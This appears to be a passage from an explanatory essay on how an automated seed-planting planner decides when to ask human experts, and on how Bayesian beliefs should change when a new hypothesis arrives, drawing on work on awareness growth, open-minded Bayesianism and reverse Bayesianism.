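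Frequent false alarms also make people more likely to ignore real ones. Suppose a planner makes 100 separate decisions a day, and its model set is inadequate for one of them. If its test flags 90% of inadequate sets and 5% of adequate ones, the planner will send five or six unnecessary requests for every necessary one. If it waits for enough data to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1% while still catching 90% of inadequate sets, about nine in ten of its requests will be necessary.

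A planner that waits for more data may ask too late. If an expert needs one week to reply and the planner then needs three weeks to test the answer by growing seeds, the planner has to ask at least four weeks before the main sowing. At that deadline it should apply the asking rule to whatever evidence it has, even if the alarm hasn't sounded. Drivers have far less time, so when a car's monitor detects a problem, it may already be too late for a person to help, and the backup then has to act alone.

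People may also approve a plan without checking it carefully. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry it out. This is a good reason to have the mentor choose the action, as their agent does, instead of asking for permission.

Where approval is unavoidable, the planner's operators can measure how useful it is by planting faulty plans among the real ones. Suppose a reviewer approves every good plan but catches only 4 of 20 planted faults. If 10% of real plans are faulty, an approved plan still has about an 8% chance of being faulty, even though the approval may make everyone feel safer.

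Sometimes nobody has a better model. If h is the chance that people can supply one when the set is inadequate, the asking rule becomes

p × h × L > c

If the fee is 50 dollars, the loss is 500 dollars and the chance that the expert can help (h) is 20%, the planner should ask only when the probability that its models are wrong (p) exceeds 50%. If the expert were certain to help, the threshold would be 10%. With the same fee and loss, asking is never worth the fee when h is below 10%, even if the planner is certain that its models are wrong. The planner can estimate h by recording how often earlier replies led to better predictions.

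L may also be smaller than it appears, because a planner that knows its models are wrong need not act on them. After 350 of 1,000 seeds have germinated, the planner can plan for a rate of 0.30, which is about the lowest rate the betting test has not ruled out. That costs 333 dollars, 47 more than someone who knew the true rate would spend, so a 50-dollar expert would cost more than they could save on this order. The expert could still be worth paying if the next packet might contain a different mixture of old and fresh seeds, because the range measured on this packet might not apply to it.

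## How should beliefs be divided when a new hypothesis arrives?

Suppose the seed expert replies that the germination rate is 0.35. The planner can use Bayes' rule to update on new evidence, but not to add a hypothesis it had never considered. It has already divided all its belief among three models, so it must take some from them to give the new one a share. It must also decide whether the 1,000 seeds it has already counted should support a hypothesis that the expert chose after seeing the count. Philosophers call the general problem awareness growth.

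### A share for "something else"

One solution is to reserve some belief in advance for the catch-all, "none of the above". In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested adding the catch-all to the list of hypotheses without giving it a numerical probability. John Earman later described it as a store of probability, some of which is shaved off for each new theory. A planner that knows its own record can estimate the size of that store. If its list has been incomplete 30% of the time, it can give the catch-all 30% and each of its three models 23.3%.

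Updating beliefs with Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, which is hard to specify when one hypothesis is just "something else". In a discussion published in 1962, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested completing any list of hypotheses with "something else". George Barnard objected that nobody knows the probability that a penny lands heads if "something else" is true. Savage accepted that such probabilities are vague in practice.

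The seed planner likewise can't calculate how probable 350 seedlings were if all its models are false. It therefore can't work out the catch-all's new share, or the exact share of any model, since the shares must add up to one. It can compare its models with one another, though, because that unknown probability cancels out. The 0.5 model is still about 4 million times as probable as the 0.2 model.

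### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turn the catch-all into a procedure they call open-minded Bayesianism. Most of the time the planner ignores the catch-all and treats its beliefs as conditional on one of its models being true. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the planner does three things:

1. It goes back to its starting beliefs and moves part of the catch-all's share to the new hypothesis.
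2. It keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses the same.
3. It applies Bayes' rule to all the data it has collected, now with the new hypothesis included.

Their example is a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 0.00032 even in a careless kitchen. She then thinks of a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. If she starts with equal belief in all three, the five old results make contaminated strips 3,125 times as likely as a careless kitchen.

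Wenmackers and Romeijn's procedure also answers the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Once someone is certain of a piece of evidence, updating on it again changes nothing, so old evidence seems unable to support a new theory. The procedure allows it to, because the inspector works out what she would have believed if she had considered the third hypothesis from the start.

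Suppose the seed planner moves 10 of the catch-all's 30 percentage points to the expert's hypothesis. The results from the 1,000 old seeds are about 7 × 10^19 times as likely under 0.35 as under 0.5. The new model started at 10% and the 0.5 model at 23.3%, so the final odds are about 3 × 10^19 to one in favour of the new model.

Those odds look suspicious, because the expert got 0.35 by dividing 350 by 1,000. A worse proposer could write out the exact sequence of 1,000 successes and failures and add that the next seed is certain to germinate. That hypothesis gives the old data a probability of 1, which is about 10^281 times the probability under the true rate of 0.35. No reasonable difference in starting belief would offset that factor.

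### How overfitted hypotheses can get in the way of the truth

A hypothesis is overfitted if it matches past data closely only because someone tailored it to that data. One overfitted hypothesis does little lasting harm, since its next few predictions will probably fail. But *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) proves that an endless supply of them can keep an open-minded planner from ever settling on the true hypothesis, even after someone has proposed it.

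Suppose a planner is predicting tosses of a fair coin and already has the fair-coin hypothesis, with a quarter of its belief left in the catch-all. New hypotheses arrive one at a time. The first takes half the catch-all's share, the second takes half of what remains, and so on. Each one fits all the past tosses perfectly, gives the next toss a 90% chance of heads, and gives every later toss a 50% chance.

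The tenth new hypothesis starts with only 1/4,096 of the planner's belief. Suppose it arrives 14 tosses after the ninth. The older hypotheses gave at least 13 of those tosses a probability of one half each, so the new one's probability relative to theirs rises by a factor of at least 2^13, or 8,192. It is then at least twice as probable as all the others together, and the planner gives heads a probability of about 0.77 or more. The next new hypothesis has the same effect if the gap before it is just one toss longer. Limiting the total share of belief that new hypotheses can take therefore doesn't help, because each one can arrive late enough for its perfect record to outweigh its small share.

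Sterkenburg and de Heide fix this by ignoring the new hypothesis's record on old data. The planner acts as if the new hypothesis had predicted the old data exactly as well as the planner did. The hypothesis then starts with the share of belief the planner chose for it, and only later data can change that share. In the coin example, the tenth new hypothesis would move the planner's prediction by only about 0.0001.

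They prove that if the true hypothesis ever joins the set, this "forward-looking" planner's probability for the next observation will approach the true probability (with probability 1), however many false hypotheses are added later. They suspect the same holds for predictions about the more distant future, but have not proved it.

The seed planner's named models now hold 80 points, 10 of them on the new model. The new model therefore starts at odds of 1 to 7 against the old models, whose points are nearly all on a germination rate of 0.5. If 35 of the next 100 seeds germinate, that result favours a rate of 0.35 over 0.5 by about 97 to one.

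| How the planner treats the 0.35 model | Odds of 0.35 against 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Full credit for the 1,000 old seeds | 3 × 10^19 to 1 |
| No credit, on arrival | 1 to 7 |
| No credit, after 100 new seeds | 14 to 1 |
| No credit, after 200 new seeds | 1,300 to 1 |

Earman worried that each new theory would get a smaller share of the catch-all than the last, until new theories had "not much of a fighting chance". This is a minor problem when data are easy to collect. If the 0.35 model were the tenth new hypothesis and each had taken half the remaining catch-all, it would start at odds of about 1 to 3,400 against the 0.5 model and still draw level after about 180 new seeds.

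### When old evidence deserves credit

Ignoring old data can waste good evidence. In 1915, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Physicists rightly counted this in the theory's favour, because Einstein had no adjustable number to make it fit. The inspector's hypothesis that the strips were contaminated also deserves some credit, since contamination is an ordinary fault that she could have listed before the tests.

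The seed expert did adjust a number after seeing the result, but only the rate. Nobody could have tailored the flexible rival from the betting test to the result, because it predicted each seed in advance, yet it still beats the 0.5 model by about 2.7 × 10^18 to one. Choosing the rate afterwards therefore exaggerated the evidence by a factor of only about 26. The repair prevents this exaggeration, but it also discards a great deal of sound evidence.

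The repair makes more sense when nobody knows how many hypotheses the proposer tried or how closely it tailored them to the data, as with a language model that has read all the data. Murphy's program nevertheless scores new laws on data its language model has already seen. A planner could instead hide half its data from the proposer. If the expert had seen only the first 500 seeds and proposed 0.35, and 175 of the other 500 had germinated, those hidden seeds would favour 0.35 over 0.5 by about 8 billion to one. The planner could count that evidence in full, provided it did not keep asking for proposals until one happened to fit the hidden half.

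### Keeping the old ratios

The second step of open-minded Bayesianism keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses fixed. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule of this kind in 2013 and named it reverse Bayesianism. If P is a person's belief before the awareness growth and P⁺ is their belief after it, then for any two old possibilities A and B that can't both be true,

P(A) ÷ P(B) = P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B)

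The philosopher Richard Bradley defends a broader version. Suppose someone thinks cold rain is four times as likely as cold snow, then realises that it might be misty instead. Bradley's rule lets both probabilities fall but keeps rain four times as likely as snow, since the possibility of mist seems to be no reason to change that ratio.

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) gives two cases that cause trouble for this rule. In one, you are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you assume that the tails side shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The fractions in the last column are only examples of sensible answers.

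| Case | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | Landlord 1/2, Bob 1/2 | Landlord 1/3, Bob 1/3, another tenant 1/3 |
| Coin | Heads 1/2, lion 1/2 | Heads 1/2, lion 1/4, Stonehenge 1/4 |

In the singer case, the ratio of the landlord to Bob stays the same, while the probability that a tenant is singing rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The ratio of heads to tails also stays the same in the coin case, but the lion becomes less likely than heads. The old beliefs had the same structure in both cases, so no rule based only on those beliefs can give both answers. Mahtani concludes that people must already have some attitude toward possibilities they have not consciously considered. In the coin case, it is easy to identify the relevant background knowledge, which is that a fair coin lands tails half the time whatever its tails side shows.

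A planner can avoid the singer problem by preserving probability ratios only among complete models, which include everything that affects the data. Suppose someone suggests that the germination rate is 0.5 and the camera misses 30% of seedlings. The planner can keep the old ratio between "0.5 with a perfect camera" and "0.2 with a perfect camera". The broader claim that the rate is 0.5 then becomes more probable relative to the claim that it is 0.2, just as "a tenant is singing" did relative to "the landlord is singing". The coin case is different because it adds a new possible observation, and Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that their method doesn't cover such changes.

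### New possibilities that change the meaning of old evidence

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever the new possibility affects how the old ones compare. In one example, a man's partner says she has to work late, but he sees her entering his best friend's house and concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend points out that they may be planning his surprise birthday party, which he had not considered. An affair should now seem less likely relative to the two being just friends.

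Joe Roussos defends reverse Bayesianism by dividing such changes into two stages. The person first extends their beliefs to the new possibility, keeping the old ratios, and then revises them. Steele and Stefánsson consider a similar reply and reject it because the second stage seems unmotivated. The man has learned nothing new about his partner, so it is unclear what would prompt him to revise his beliefs.

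In this example, however, the old evidence can do that. Suppose that before the visit he gave an affair a probability of 1% and friendship 99%. A secret visit has a probability of 50% if they are having an affair and 0.1% if they are just friends, so after the visit the odds are about 5 to 1 in favour of an affair. When he thinks of the party, he can keep the original 1% and 99%, and divide the 99% into 2% for friends planning a party and 97% for friends who are not. If a secret visit also has a probability of 50% when friends are planning a party, the odds after the visit become about 2.2 to 1 in favour of friendship. His original ratio was right before the visit, and the result changes because he has reassessed what the visit means.

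This supports Roussos's reply when someone can separate their starting beliefs from their evidence. People often can't, because they don't remember what they believed before they saw each piece of evidence. A planner that stores its data and starting beliefs can easily separate them. But it must then give the new hypothesis credit for old evidence. The forward-looking repair doesn't allow this, so the planner can't use both methods on the same data.

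### Do the arguments for Bayes' rule settle the matter?

Philosophers have good arguments for updating by Bayes' rule, but these arguments don't settle how to respond to a new hypothesis. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew extends six of them to awareness growth and finds that they no longer all support the same conclusion.

According to two of the arguments, a planner should adopt whichever plan for changing its beliefs has the best expected result. This works for evidence because the planner can list the possible results of an experiment beforehand. But it can't list hypotheses it hasn't thought of, so these two arguments don't restrict how it responds to a new one.

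Two others show that unless people's present beliefs are a weighted average of the beliefs they might come to hold, they do worse than they need to, for example by accepting bets that are certain to lose money. This requirement allows almost any single change in belief, because an opposite change in other circumstances could balance it.

The last two use a person's present beliefs to judge which new beliefs would be best. They require an old possibility to keep its total probability when a new idea only divides it, but they require nothing when the new idea lies outside all the old possibilities.

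Pettigrew thinks that even this last requirement is too strict. Suppose you give equal probabilities to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of 1/4, which raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. Pettigrew argues that old beliefs have authority only while they still reflect how a person sees the world, and a new possibility can show that they were based on an incomplete list of possibilities.

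Equal division may be reasonable for someone who started with no information about Jan, but it would be dangerous for a planner that gets its hypotheses from a language model. If the model listed ten kinds of liberal, equal division would raise the total for liberals to 83% without any evidence about Jan. A planner should keep the old total unless it can identify what was wrong with its earlier division.

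### Defending orthodox Bayesianism

De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesianism can already describe awareness growth, though many philosophers think it has to change first. The paper leaves open which rules should govern the change in belief. On the orthodox view, anyone who has a belief about A also has one about "not A". Someone who wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems must therefore already have some belief about "neither", the catch-all. When they think of short stories, they divide "neither" into "short stories" and "something else still". On this view, every case of awareness growth is a finer division of possibilities the person already had beliefs about.

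De Canson answers the usual objection, that nobody can sensibly assign a probability to a hypothesis whose content they don't know, by arguing that people can still know useful things about it. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it may be quite likely that it is neither a novel nor poetry. Conversely, someone can know exactly what novels and poems are and have no idea which the friend would choose.

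A planner can estimate the catch-all's starting probability from its track record, which is a good answer to doubts about that probability. Steele and Stefánsson still doubt that an ordinary reasoner can access the full range of possibilities needed to define the catch-all precisely. Barnard's objection also remains, because a planner can know that its list is incomplete 30% of the time without knowing what the missing hypothesis predicts.

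A planner can partly answer Barnard's objection by using the flexible rival's predictions for the catch-all. If the catch-all starts at 30% and 35 of the first 100 seeds germinate, the catch-all's probability rises to about 92% before anyone has proposed a germination rate of 0.35. But the rival covers only fixed germination rates. If fresh and dead seeds alternated along the tray, the catch-all would fall from 30% to about 5% after 1,000 seeds, even though none of the planner's models would be true.
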